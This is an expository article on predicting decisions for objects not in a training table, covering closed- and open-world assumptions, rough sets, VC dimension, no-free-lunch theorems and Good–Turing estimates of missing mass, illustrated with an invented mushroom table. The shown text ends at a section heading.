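# Predicting decisions for new objects under open-world and closed-world assumptions

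## Decision tables, new objects and the two assumptions

Many prediction problems start from a table of past cases. Each row stands for one object, such as a patient, a customer or a mushroom. The last column holds a decision about the object, such as a diagnosis or a toxicity level, and the other columns hold features that an observer can record beforehand. A learner, which may be a person or a program, then has to decide about an object outside the table. If the new object has the same feature values as some row, the learner can copy that row's decision. If it has a colour that no row contains, any decision rests on an assumption about how recorded objects bear on unrecorded ones. The competing assumptions are usually called the closed-world assumption and the open-world assumption, but logicians, rough set theorists and machine learning researchers mean different things by both terms.

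Much of the vocabulary comes from rough set theory, which Zdzisław Pawlak developed in the early 1980s for analysing data tables, including tables whose features do not determine the decision. *Rough Sets*, by Komorowski, Pawlak and colleagues, starts with a finite set U of objects and a finite set A of features. Each feature a is a function that assigns to every object x a value a(x) from that feature's value set. Adding a column for the decision d gives a decision table. In these terms, supervised learning means finding the value of d for a new object from its values on the features in A.

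Two objects x and y are *indiscernible* on a set B of features if a(x) = a(y) for every a in B. Indiscernibility splits the objects into classes whose members cannot be told apart using only the features in B. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) bases this on the idea that people observe the world only up to a granularity that depends on the information they have.

A decision table is *consistent* if objects with the same value for every feature always have the same decision. One example table from Komorowski and colleagues is inconsistent. It lists seven patients, each with an age band, a motor score for the legs and a decision on whether the patient walks. Two patients aged 31–45 both have a motor score of 1–25, but only one of them walks. Another two patients also share both values, but neither walks, so they don't conflict. According to Grzymala-Busse's *Rough Set Theory with Applications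 to Data Mining*, conflicting rows usually mean that the table lacks a relevant feature.

### Four mushrooms and four newcomers

Take an invented table of four mushrooms. Toxicity runs from 0 to 10, and a mushroom counts as poisonous from 5 up.

| Object | Cap | Odour | Habitat | Ring | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | brown | none | wood | single | 1 |
| o2 | red | foul | wood | single | 9 |
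| o3 | brown | foul | meadow | absent | 8 |
| o4 | white | none | meadow | absent | 2 |

The table is consistent because no two rows agree on all four features. Odour alone determines whether a recorded mushroom is poisonous, since both foul-smelling ones are poisonous and both odourless ones are not. It does not determine the score, because o1 and o4 are both odourless but score 1 and 2. Consistency therefore depends on which features the learner keeps and on how finely the decision column divides the objects.

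Now four more mushrooms turn up, with no toxicity on record.

| Object | Cap | Odour | Habitat | Ring | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | brown | none | meadow | single | the combination |
| n2 | green | none | wood | single | the cap |
| n3 | brown | almond | wood | single | the odour |
| n4 | green | almond | sand | double | every value |

Each of n1's four values occurs in training, but no training row has all four. The recorded values allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 descriptions, and the table holds four of them, so n1 is one of twenty new combinations. Even though all its values are known, the training rows support conflicting answers for n1. Odour separates the poisonous rows from the edible ones, and by that feature n1 is edible. Cap and habitat together also separate them, but on those two features n1 matches o3, a brown meadow mushroom with a toxicity of 8.

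Mushrooms n2 and n3 each differ from o1 in one value, so they are equally close to it by a plain count of shared values. But n3 is harder to judge because its unseen value is its odour, the only feature that separates poisonous from edible mushrooms on its own, whereas the odour of n2 appears in the training table. Mushroom n4 shares no value with any training row. Adding green, almond, sand and double to the value sets raises the number of possible descriptions to 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108, of which 84 contain at least one value missing from the training table.

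### What "closed world" means

In logic, the closed-world and open-world assumptions concern how to treat statements that the known facts don't prove. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) studied programs that deduce answers from a store of facts. Under his closed-world assumption, any statement the facts don't prove true counts as false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, we conclude that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, a statement counts as true or false only if the facts prove it so, and some statements may remain undecided.

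Reiter's other example has four teachers, three students and four recorded pairs of who teaches whom. The question is who does *not* teach student B. Two of the teachers are recorded as teaching B, so a reader expects the names of the other two. Open-world reasoning returns no names, because nothing in the record rules out that those two teach B. To get the expected answer, someone would also have to enter the eight negative pairs, and in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones. The closed-world assumption makes those entries unnecessary, but it presumes total knowledge of the domain. The terms are still used this way. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests AI models on the same facts under open, closed and locally closed assumptions. Under the open assumption, the right answer about a statement that is neither given nor derivable is "unknown".

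Reiter's closed-world assumption gives alarming results for the mushrooms. If a database lists facts of the form "x is poisonous" and nothing in it proves that n1 is poisonous, then under the assumption n1 is not poisonous. The same holds for n4 and every other mushroom that nobody has tested. If the database also lists edible mushrooms and contains the law that every mushroom is either poisonous or edible, neither "n1 is poisonous" nor "n1 is edible" can be proved. Both are then false under the assumption, which contradicts the law. Reiter showed that the same failure occurs in a database containing only "P holds of a or P holds of b", which becomes inconsistent once the assumption is added. He proved that this cannot happen to a consistent database of Horn clauses, which have at most one positive part each, but the mushroom law has two positive parts, so his proof does not cover it. Reiter's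 assumption is therefore unsuitable for predicting decisions, whatever its merits for timetables.

Lech Polkowski's work on rough sets applies the phrase to the set of objects. *On rough mereology and VC-dimension in treatment of decision prediction* (Polkowski, 2024) calls a decision system closed if it does not admit new objects and open if it does, in particular objects whose sets of feature values are new to the system. Objects n1 to n4 are all of this kind. This sense of "closed" is nearer to what Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, named the domain closure assumption, a separate principle that the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are. A table can satisfy that principle without anyone inferring that a fact is false because it is missing. Decision tables include explicit negative information, as *Defining Rough Sets by Extended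 Logic Programs* points out, so the harmlessness of o1 is recorded in the table and does not have to be inferred from a missing entry.

Polkowski's open systems are still closed in one respect, because the set of possible decisions is fixed from the start. In his standard case, this set is an interval of real numbers, like the toxicity scale.

In machine learning, the two assumptions usually concern the set of classes. In *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the closed setting has the same classes in testing as in training, while the open setting has additional classes in the test data. Both settings involve new objects. *Ignorance-Aware Approaches and Algorithms for Prototype Selection in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a classifier trained on green and red points. Under the closed-world assumption, the classifier assigns every part of the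 space to green or red, and can only be unsure which of the two is right. Under the open-world assumption, it leaves some of the space unassigned, because a point there may belong to neither colour.

| Field | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (Reiter) | what the facts do not prove is false | what they do not prove or refute is unknown |
| Decision systems (Polkowski) | no new objects arrive | new objects may arrive, with new sets of values |
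| Machine learning (Zhu and colleagues) | every test class occurs in training | some test classes do not occur in training |

The same problem can be closed in one of these senses and open in another. Sorting n1 to n4 into edible and poisonous is open in Polkowski's sense but closed in the sense used in most of machine learning. An airline database can follow Reiter's closed-world rule today and still receive new flights next month. A museum cabinet that will never gain another specimen is closed to new objects, but if the label for one ring is illegible and the curator writes "unknown", the curator is using Reiter's open-world assumption.

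Usage also varies within machine learning. In the abstract of their review, Zhu and colleagues extend the closed-world assumption to include a stationary environment and a model that stays fixed once in use. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, reserve "open-world" for systems that go on to learn the unknown classes, and note that a few papers use it differently, for example for recognition when many classes are rare. Because the terms have so many meanings, it is more useful to ask where the objects come from.

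### Where new objects come from, and what counts as an error

When there are no new objects, every object that needs a decision is already a row in the table. If the table is consistent, the learner looks the object up and makes no errors. If the table is inconsistent, "error" means disagreement with the recorded decisions, and some error is unavoidable. Pawlak's *Rough set theory and its applications* gives a table of telephone customers who did or did not leave their operator. One profile (a medium number of incoming calls, a medium number of outgoing calls within the network, and few outgoing calls to other operators) covers 420 customers, of whom 220 left and 200 stayed. The best possible rule using these three features predicts that all 420 leave, so it is wrong about 200 of the 1,000 customers in the table.

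**New objects from the training distribution.** Here the training objects and the future ones come independently from one fixed probability distribution. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. For example, someone picks mushrooms at random from a very large forest, has the first batch tested, and keeps picking in the same way. The picks are independent because one pick does not alter the chances for the next, as it would if the picker took whole clusters. They are identically distributed because the chances stay the same, which would no longer hold if the picker moved to another forest.

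The error of a rule h is then the probability that it gets the next object wrong, P(h(x) ≠ d(x)). This is an average over the forest, so a low error doesn't guarantee a correct decision for a particular mushroom. If green caps make up 1% of the forest, a rule with an error of 2% may be wrong about every one of them. The average also includes picks whose descriptions appear in the training data, for which the rule can copy the recorded decision. The error rate on the remaining picks, the *off-training-set error*, can be much higher.

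When new objects are arbitrary, no distribution governs which ones arrive, and an adversary may choose them. A probability of error then has no meaning, so theorists count mistakes as the learner predicts a decision for each object and then learns the correct one. Polkowski's procedure, which compares each new object with the training objects by the values they share, fits this setting. An expert supplies the exact decision each time, and Polkowski describes this as close to online learning, the branch of learning theory that studies such sequences. If the adversary may also pick the correct decision after seeing the prediction, every prediction can be wrong, so any bound on the number of mistakes requires limits on which decisions are possible.

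When the decision is numerical, one must also choose whether to judge a prediction by the size of its error or by whether it puts the object in the right class, wherever the objects come from. For example, predicting 4 for a mushroom whose toxicity is 5 is off by only one point but classifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, while predicting 5 for a toxicity of 9 is off by four points but still correctly classifies the mushroom as poisonous.

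### What can be new about an object

An unseen value does not show that the i.i.d. assumption has failed. If 1% of the mushrooms in the forest have green caps, four random picks contain no green cap with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. So n2 can turn up in an unchanged forest because the training table is short.

The distribution can also change while every value stays familiar. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a study of models for tabular data, distinguishes two ways this happens. In *covariate shift*, the mix of objects changes but the decision for a given description does not, as when the picker spends more time in meadows. In *concept shift*, the mix stays the same but the decisions change, as when polluted soil makes a harmless kind of mushroom toxic. The old table is then misleading about that kind even when a new mushroom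 matches a row exactly, so looking up the answer is no longer safe. The study also treats the addition or loss of a whole column as another kind of change. A new measurement of spore colour would be an unseen feature, whereas green is an unseen value of a feature the learner already has.

A missing value differs from an unseen one. The odour of n3 is known to be almond, which no training mushroom has. If the note of a specimen's odour has washed off, the odour is unknown and may well be foul or none. Grzymala-Busse distinguishes a *lost* value, which someone erased or forgot to enter, from a *"do not care"* condition, where the expert reached the decision without needing the value. To induce rules, his method takes each value of a feature and collects the cases that have it. A case with a lost value goes into none of these collections, and a case with a "do not care" condition goes into all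 of them. Neither treatment suits almond. Treating it as lost would discard the knowledge that the odour is neither foul nor absent, and treating it as "do not care" would match n3 with both the foul-smelling mushrooms and the odourless ones.

A new class is a value that does not appear in the table's decision column. For example, the table may record only "edible" and "poisonous" when the right answer for a new mushroom is "hallucinogenic". Zhu and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model trained on existing lung data encounters COVID-19. An object from a new class may not look unusual. If a hallucinogenic mushroom is brown, odourless and single-ringed and grows in a wood, it is indiscernible from o1, and the four features cannot reveal that its class is new. The problem is less severe with a numerical scale, because the possible values are known in advance, including a toxicity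 of 5, which no training mushroom has.

### Families of rules and their VC dimension

Most guarantees about new objects start from a family of rules chosen before the learner sees the data, such as all rules that depend on odour alone. A problem is *realizable* for a family if some rule in the family is always right, about future objects as well as recorded ones. The rule "poisonous if the odour is foul" makes no error on o1 to o4, but it is wrong about n3 if n3 proves poisonous. In that case "poisonous unless there is no odour", which fits the same four rows, would be right about n3 too. If some almond-scented mushrooms are poisonous and others are not, no rule based on odour alone is always right, so the problem is not realizable for that family. A perfect fit to the training table therefore cannot prove that a problem is realizable, but an inconsistent table can prove that it is not, for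 every family of rules that use only the table's features, provided the recorded decisions are correct.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of rules is. Each rule corresponds to the set of objects that it marks as poisonous. In the definition that Polkowski uses, a family of sets *shatters* a non-empty set S if, for every subset T of S, some member f of the family satisfies f ∩ S = T. This means that the rules can label the objects in S in every possible way. The VC dimension is m if the family shatters some set of m objects and no set of m + 1. If there is no such m, it is infinite. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the number of training examples that a learner needs for a given accuracy grows with the VC dimension, whatever the distribution.

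The simplest cases involve points on a line. Suppose the table also recorded cap width, and consider all rules of the form "poisonous if the cap is at least t centimetres wide". A single mushroom 6 cm wide is poisonous under t = 5 and edible under t = 7, so this family of rules shatters it. With two mushrooms, 4 cm and 6 cm wide, any rule that labels the narrower one poisonous also labels the wider one poisonous, so no rule can label only the narrower one poisonous. The family has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many rules.

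Intervals are more flexible. Under the rule "poisonous if the width lies between s and t", the interval from 3 to 5 contains only the 4 cm mushroom, 5 to 7 contains only the 6 cm one, 3 to 7 contains both, and 7 to 8 contains neither. If we add a third mushroom 8 cm wide, no interval contains 4 and 8 but not 6. The same problem arises for any three widths, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

Unordered values such as odours have no such built-in limits. If rules can assign any label to each odour, their family shatters any set of mushrooms with different odours, but no set in which two share an odour. Its VC dimension is therefore the number of possible odours, which is two when only none and foul are possible and three when almond is added. If rules can label each full description separately, the VC dimension is 24 with the recorded values and 108 with the new ones. A learner that allows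 all these rules can change its prediction for n3 from edible to poisonous without changing its fit to any training row.

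## What training data imply about objects they do not contain

With two possible decisions, there are 2²⁴ ways to label the 24 mushroom descriptions that the recorded values allow. The table fixes four of the labels and leaves 20 free, so 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, labellings fit it. In exactly half of them n1 is poisonous, because each labelling can be paired with the one that differs from it only at n1, which also fits the table. The same is true for each of the other 19 unseen descriptions.

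If caps can also be green, there are 32 descriptions, of which 28 are unseen. Then 2²⁸, or 268,435,456, labellings fit the table, and n2 is poisonous in half of them, although it matches the harmless o1 in everything but cap colour. In general, with k possible decisions and u unseen descriptions, k^u labellings fit the data, and k^(u−1) of them assign any given decision to any given unseen description (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*). If toxicity is a whole-number score from 0 to 10, n1 has each score in one-eleventh of the labellings.

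The table alone therefore gives no information about n1. A learner needs some reason to favour certain labellings over others, and the no-free-lunch theorems cover the case where it has none.

### The no-free-lunch argument

David Wolpert and Schaffer developed the argument in the early 1990s. In 1992 Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, proved that a priori reasoning cannot justify any link between reproducing the training set and being right outside it. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, described the result as a conservation law, under which good performance in some learning situations comes with equally bad performance in others. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, reconstruct it, the simplest version for classification rests on these premises:

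1. There are finitely many descriptions, each with one correct decision, and the training table leaves some descriptions out.
2. A learning algorithm is a function from training tables to rules. Nothing except the table goes into it.
3. Only errors on unseen descriptions count.
4. Every wrong decision costs one point and every right decision costs nothing (*zero-one loss*).
5. All labellings of the descriptions are equally likely.

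Every algorithm therefore has an expected error of 1/2 on unseen descriptions. Suppose an algorithm receives the mushroom table and returns a rule. Whatever the rule predicts for n1, half of the labellings that fit the table differ from it, and the same is true of every other unseen description. Exactly one labelling matches the rule on all 20, one differs on all 20, and 184,756 differ on exactly ten. These counts are the same for any rule an algorithm might return. They also don't depend on which decisions the table records, so the average error is still 1/2 across all the tables the learner might have received.

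Wolpert and Schaffer's own version allows decisions to be probabilistic, so two mushrooms with the same description may differ in toxicity. Premise 5 then becomes the assumption that, for each description, the probability that a mushroom is poisonous is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected error on unseen descriptions is still 1/2, whatever the frequencies of the objects.

Wolpert applied the result to *cross-validation*, the standard practice of trying several algorithms on held-out parts of the training data and keeping the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most errors. According to Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on unseen objects in, loosely speaking, as many situations as it does worse.

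This equality depends on zero-one loss. Wolpert noted in a working paper that other ways of counting errors, such as squared error, make some algorithms better than others in advance. Suppose that every toxicity score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Predicting 5 for every new mushroom gives an average squared error of 10, whereas predicting 0 gives 35. Predicting 5 does better because 5 is in the middle of the scale, not because of anything in the training rows.

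### Are all labellings equally likely?

Most critics have attacked the premise that all labellings are equally likely. Of the 24 mushroom descriptions, 12 have a foul odour. Suppose a tester has tried 11 of these and found them all poisonous. Most people would avoid the twelfth, but it is poisonous in exactly half of the labellings consistent with those results. If all labellings are equally likely, the labels are independent coin tosses, so testing some descriptions reveals nothing about the others, and the premise amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Rao and colleagues made this objection in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995), where they accept Schaffer's law but find it relevant only in "a uniformly random universe". The result also holds for some uneven weightings of the labellings, but only those that keep a certain symmetry.

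Wolpert replied that anyone who rejects the uniform weighting must show that the true weighting favours their own algorithm, and that if one averages over all possible weightings, all algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that nothing justifies treating all weightings alike either. They also doubt that the universe has any objective probability distribution over learning situations, and place the burden of proof on Wolpert because his claim requires one. Their reply seems right against the claim that all algorithms are equally good, but it does not explain why a mushroom picker should give odour more weight than habitat.

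Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience in other forests, where foul-smelling mushrooms may have turned out poisonous, does not by itself supply the reason. The same count applies when each forest is treated as a single object and its complete labelling as the decision. However many forests one has labelled completely, every labelling of the next forest is consistent with that record and has an equal share of the possibilities. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed function from inputs to outputs, that survive a day only if they return the day's number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains all functions in equal proportions, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day's number. Selection improves later performance only if the initial population already favours some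 functions.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that every successful learner starts with a bias that did not come from data. They propose favouring rules that a short computer program can express, given the information already available. The ideal version of this preference is not computable, and it is still an assumption about which labellings to favour.

A weaker theorem holds without any weighting of the labellings. Every algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. For example, if a learner always judges by odour, one of the labellings that fit the mushroom table makes it wrong about all 20 unseen descriptions. An algorithm that returns this labelling regardless of the data would be right about all 20. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that counts errors on all objects, seen and unseen. In this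 version, if the sample is no larger than half the number of possible descriptions, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/4 in some situation where another algorithm makes no errors.

The worst case in the textbook proof spreads the objects evenly over the descriptions. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that real data rarely look like this, and shows that the original theorem no longer holds if the objects are known to be concentrated on relatively few descriptions. In that case, a small table may cover most future objects.

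Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly dispute the premise that a learning algorithm's only input is the table. Many standard methods also need a family of rules. *Empirical risk minimization*, for example, picks the rule in a given family that makes the fewest errors on the training table. A learner who supplies the family of odour rules makes an assumption openly, and can then prove that the method does nearly as well as any rule in that family. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point about methods that weight simpler and more complex rules differently. Their guarantees are still relative to a restrictive choice that someone has to make before seeing the data.

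### The average error over future draws

The best-known guarantee of this kind uses the VC dimension of the family and the i.i.d. assumption. Let N be the number of training rows and v the VC dimension. For a rule h, let Ê(h) be the fraction of training rows that it gets wrong and E(h) the probability that it gets the next object wrong. A version in Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of lecture slides, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in the family satisfies

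E(h) ≤ Ê(h) + √[ (8v ln(2eN/v) + 8 ln(4/δ)) / N ],

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a picker has gathered 10,000 random mushrooms and wants 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. For rules that use only odour, with two possible odours, v is 2 and the margin, which is the square root in the bound, is 0.14. An odour rule with no training errors therefore has an error of at most 14%. For rules that may label all 24 descriptions separately, v is 24 and the margin is 0.39. The picker would need about 100,000 mushrooms to reduce it to 0.14. With only the four mushrooms in the table, the margin exceeds 1 even for odour rules, so the bound is uninformative.

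The picker has to know v in advance, which is a problem in an open world. If almond is a possible odour, v for the odour rules is 3 instead of 2, and the margin for 10,000 mushrooms rises to 0.16. If the number of odours is unlimited, v is infinite and the bound does not apply.

The 95% means that the inequality holds for every rule in the family in at least 95% of random training tables of this size. E(h) is an average over future objects, so it depends mostly on common descriptions, most of which the table already contains.

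This guarantee and the no-free-lunch theorem can both be true, even when nearly all future objects are new. The VC bound limits the gap between training error and future error, but it does not guarantee a low training error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare empirical risk minimization with its opposite, which picks the rule with the most training errors. According to learning theory, the first method picks a rule close to the best in the family, and the second picks one close to the worst. Under the no-free-lunch premises, both have an expected error of 1/2 on unseen objects. These results are consistent because even the best rule in the family is wrong about half the time when the labels are coin tosses and the table is large compared with the family.

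The coin-toss argument also appears in learning theory, in a proof by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1988) that Mohri presents. The proof uses v objects that the family shatters. One of them has nearly all the probability and the others share the rest equally, so a typical table misses at least half of the rare ones. Because the family can label the missing objects in every way, any learner gets half of them wrong on average across the labellings, and so must do at least that badly on at least one labelling. Therefore, for any learner and any family with v above 1, there are a distribution and a correct rule in the family for which the error exceeds (v − 1)/(32N) with a probability of at least 1%. The proof averages over the labellings only to show that a bad one exists, and does not assume that they are equally likely in reality. The harm it establishes is also limited, because the lower bound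 shrinks as the table grows.

### Error on unseen objects only

*Generalization to Unseen Cases* (Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, 2006) defines the off-training-set error as the probability that the rule is wrong about the next object, given that the object's description is not in the training table. The missing mass M is the probability that the description is not in the table, and 1 − M is the *sample coverage*.

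The link to the overall error takes two steps. By the definition of conditional probability,

off-training-set error = P(wrong and unseen) / M.

An object that is both unseen and wrongly classified is in particular wrongly classified, so P(wrong and unseen) is at most E(h). Therefore

off-training-set error ≤ E(h) / M.

Suppose that a rule has an overall error of 1% and the missing mass is 2%. Among 10,000 future objects, we expect 100 errors and 200 objects with unseen descriptions. All 100 errors may fall among those 200 objects, giving an off-training-set error of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. This case is plausible because a learner that copies the recorded decision for every known description makes all its errors on unseen ones, provided that each description has only one correct decision. For such a learner, the inequality becomes an equality.

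When the missing mass is 90%, the same 1% overall error allows an off-training-set error of at most 1.1%. Roos and colleagues also prove that the two errors never differ by more than the sample coverage, so they can differ widely only when the training table covers a large share of future objects. With many features, coverage is often tiny. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of 40 two-valued features, which allow about 1.1 trillion descriptions. If all descriptions are equally frequent and the table has fewer than a million rows, the expected difference between the two errors is less than about one in a million.

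The off-training-set error defined above is the error rate on ordinary future draws, leaving out those that match a row. For someone holding an unfamiliar mushroom, it is more relevant than an average taken mostly over familiar ones. *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) argues that Wolpert's theorem applies only if the training and test data come from distributions that do not overlap, and that this case has little relevance to machine learning. That objection does not apply to the definition above, which needs no second distribution.

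### Estimating the missing mass

The inequality is useful only if we know the missing mass, which depends on unseen objects. The usual estimate is the *Good–Turing estimator*, which divides the number of values that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on it during wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, and Good published it in 1953.

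To see why, suppose we remove one row from the table and treat it as the next object. Its value is unseen exactly if it occurs only once in the full table. Doing this for every row in turn gives the fraction of rows whose values would have been unseen. If 300 of the 10,000 rows in a customer table have a postcode that occurs only once, the next customer has about a 3% chance of having an unseen postcode.

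Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, analyse this remove-one-row method in general. They prove that its mean squared error for the missing mass is at most 3.5/N, whatever the distribution. With 10,000 rows, the typical error is at most about 1.9 percentage points, which is large next to an estimate of 3%. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, notes that no estimator can be reliably accurate *relative* to the size of the missing mass. This matters here because the bound on the off-training-set error divides by the missing mass. The same bound applies to unseen postcodes as to unseen descriptions. A rule with an overall error of 1% has an error of at most 33% on customers with unseen postcodes if they make up 3% of all customers, but the error could reach 67% if they make up only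 1.5%.

The mushroom table shows how inaccurate the estimate can be on small samples. Red and white caps each occur once in four rows, so the estimated chance of an unseen cap colour is 50%. Both odours occur twice, so the estimated chance of an unseen odour is zero, but n3 smells of almond. All four full descriptions occur once, so the estimated missing mass is 100%.

Another small example comes from Lee and Böhme, in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly On Information About the Seen*, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Ten draws give the values 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6, 3, 1. Three values (4, 5 and 6) occur once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 3/10. The values could equally be classes in the decision column. Lee and Böhme start from the exact expected missing mass, which is the sum of p(1 − p)^N over all values, where p is the probability of a value. Each term is the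 chance that N draws miss the value and the next draw produces it. They then rewrite the sum as

f₁/N − f₂/C(N,2) + f₃/C(N,3) − …,

where f₁ is the expected number of values that occur once, f₂ the expected number that occur twice, and so on, while C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k rows from N. What remains depends on the unknown probabilities but shrinks exponentially as N grows. The Good–Turing estimate is the first term, with the observed count in place of the expected one. In the example, two values occur twice and one occurs three times, so the longer formula gives 0.300 − 0.044 + 0.008, or about 26%.

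The longer formula has almost no systematic error, but its variance is too high for practical use. Lee and Böhme therefore wrote a search program that tries many equivalent ways of writing the sum and picks an estimator suited to the sample. They tested it on samples from six artificial distributions. When there were at least as many draws as possible values, the chosen estimator had a smaller mean squared error than Good–Turing in over 93% of runs, and its mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's. The gain is consistent but modest, since the typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, falls by only about a tenth.

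Other recent work uses or extends the classical Good–Turing estimator. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), which applies the missing mass to generative models, found that Good–Turing estimates were close to the true values on two artificial distributions. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) uses estimates of the missing mass to measure how unpredictable a source of symbols is. *Besting Good–Turing* proposes a method that improves on Good–Turing for the harder task of estimating the probability of every value, although earlier work had shown that Good–Turing is nearly as good as an ideal estimator with prior information about the true probabilities.

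Numerical features need a different definition of "unseen", because an exact measurement such as a cap width of 6.137 cm will almost always be new. Maurer counts an object as unseen if it lies more than a chosen distance from every training object. The estimate is then the fraction of training objects with no other training object within that distance. This works for large samples with one or two numerical features, but it can fail completely with many features. In Maurer's counterexample, nearly all the probability is spread over a huge number of points that are far from each other but close to a single central point. Almost nothing is unseen if the sample includes the centre, but almost everything is unseen if it doesn't, and in that case nothing in the sample indicates that a centre exists.

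Good–Turing also helps to estimate how often a learner is wrong about unseen objects, as well as how often they arrive. Feldman and colleagues consider a learner that copies recorded decisions for known descriptions and applies a general rule to the rest. Its training error is always zero, whatever its future error, so they estimate the future error by counting the rows whose description occurs only once and that the general rule gets wrong, then dividing by N. If 200 of 10,000 rows have a description that occurs once, and the rule is wrong about 50 of these, the learner's estimated overall error is 0.5%. Since the estimated missing mass is 2%, this suggests an error of about 25% on unseen descriptions, though the ratio is less reliable than either estimate alone.

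Their guarantee for the overall error requires each description to have one correct decision and the general rule to come from a family whose VC dimension is small compared with N. Without a limit like this, the estimate can be far off. They construct a general rule whose overall training error is an accurate guide to its future error, but which is wrong exactly about the descriptions that occur once in the sample. Combining this rule with the copied decisions produces no errors, yet the estimated error of the combination is about 37%.

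### When few rows repeat

In many tables, almost no two rows have the same description. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that a new object has a description not in the table, is then close to 100%. Roos and colleagues found the margins of error from existing Good–Turing theory too wide for tables of ordinary size, so they derived a new bound based on the number of repeated rows.

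Roos and colleagues' argument resembles the birthday problem. A table with N rows contains at most N different descriptions, so its coverage cannot exceed the combined probability of the N most common ones. If that probability were high, many of the rows would have one of those N descriptions, and some descriptions would repeat. A table with few repeats is therefore evidence that coverage is low. For each possible value of the combined probability, the researchers bound the chance of seeing so few repeats, and they rule out values for which this chance is below 5%. The highest remaining value is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the coverage and therefore on the difference between the off-training-set error and the overall error.

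Four mushrooms are too few to rule out, at the 5% level, that the table already covers the whole forest. If the forest contained only the four recorded descriptions, all equally common, four random picks would all differ with probability 4!/4⁴, or 9.4%.

Larger tables do much better. Roos and colleagues calculated their bound for 17 public data sets, including these six:

| Data set | Rows | Repeated rows | Bound on the difference |
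|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 0.10 |
| Breast Cancer (Diagnostic) | 569 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Musk | 6,598 | 17 | 0.17 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 0.65 |
| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 1.00 |

A rule for the Adult data with an overall error of 15% has an error of at most about 25% on unseen descriptions. The limit applies to all rules at once, including one chosen after studying the table, and does not depend on the VC dimension.

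The bound from Roos and colleagues can also be added to the VC bound. Suppose a rule from a family of VC dimension 2 fits a table like Abalone, with 4,177 rows and no repeats, without error. The VC bound limits the rule's overall error to 0.21, and the bound from Roos and colleagues adds 0.04. With at least 90% confidence, the rule is therefore wrong about no more than a quarter of future objects with unseen descriptions. This result requires no assumption about which labellings are likely, because if the labels were coin tosses, a rule from such a small family would have practically no chance of fitting 4,177 different rows. It counters Wolpert's remark, quoted by Roos and colleagues, that without prior assumptions the training error is "meaningless" for unseen cases. Their bound still assumes that future objects come from the same distribution as the training rows.

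Repeated rows weaken the bound because they suggest that many future objects will match a training row. A low overall error may then come mostly from matches, which leaves room for a high error elsewhere. A simpler but looser version of the bound shows the size of the effect. With r repeated rows and confidence 1 − δ, the difference is at most

3 √[ (ln(4/δ) + 2r ln N) / (2N) ].

At 95% confidence, ln(4/δ) is 4.4. In a table as large as Adult, each repeated row adds 20.8 to the sum in round brackets. The limit of 1.00 for the original Breast Cancer data is uninformative because any two error rates differ by at most 1, so it does not show that rules do badly on new patients there. For large samples with many repeats, as in the study of word frequencies, Roos and colleagues recommend the older bounds based on Good–Turing.

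### Particular values and changed distributions

These guarantees all concern averages over future draws, and even an average over unseen values alone does not determine the error rate for any one value. Suppose the 3% of customers with unseen postcodes are spread evenly over 300 postcodes, and a rule is wrong about 5% of these customers. The errors may be scattered across the postcodes, or the rule may be wrong about every customer in 15 of them and right about everyone in the other 285. The average is the same in both cases, so when a customer arrives from one of the 300, the learner cannot tell from the bounds how often the rule is wrong in that postcode.

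The bounds also require future objects to come from the same distribution as the training rows. If the company opens a branch in another city, most new customers there may have unseen postcodes, which cannot be predicted from the 300 postcodes that occurred once in the old table. Guarantees for such cases need either further assumptions about how the distribution changes or a different way of counting errors.

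## Mistake bounds when any new object may arrive

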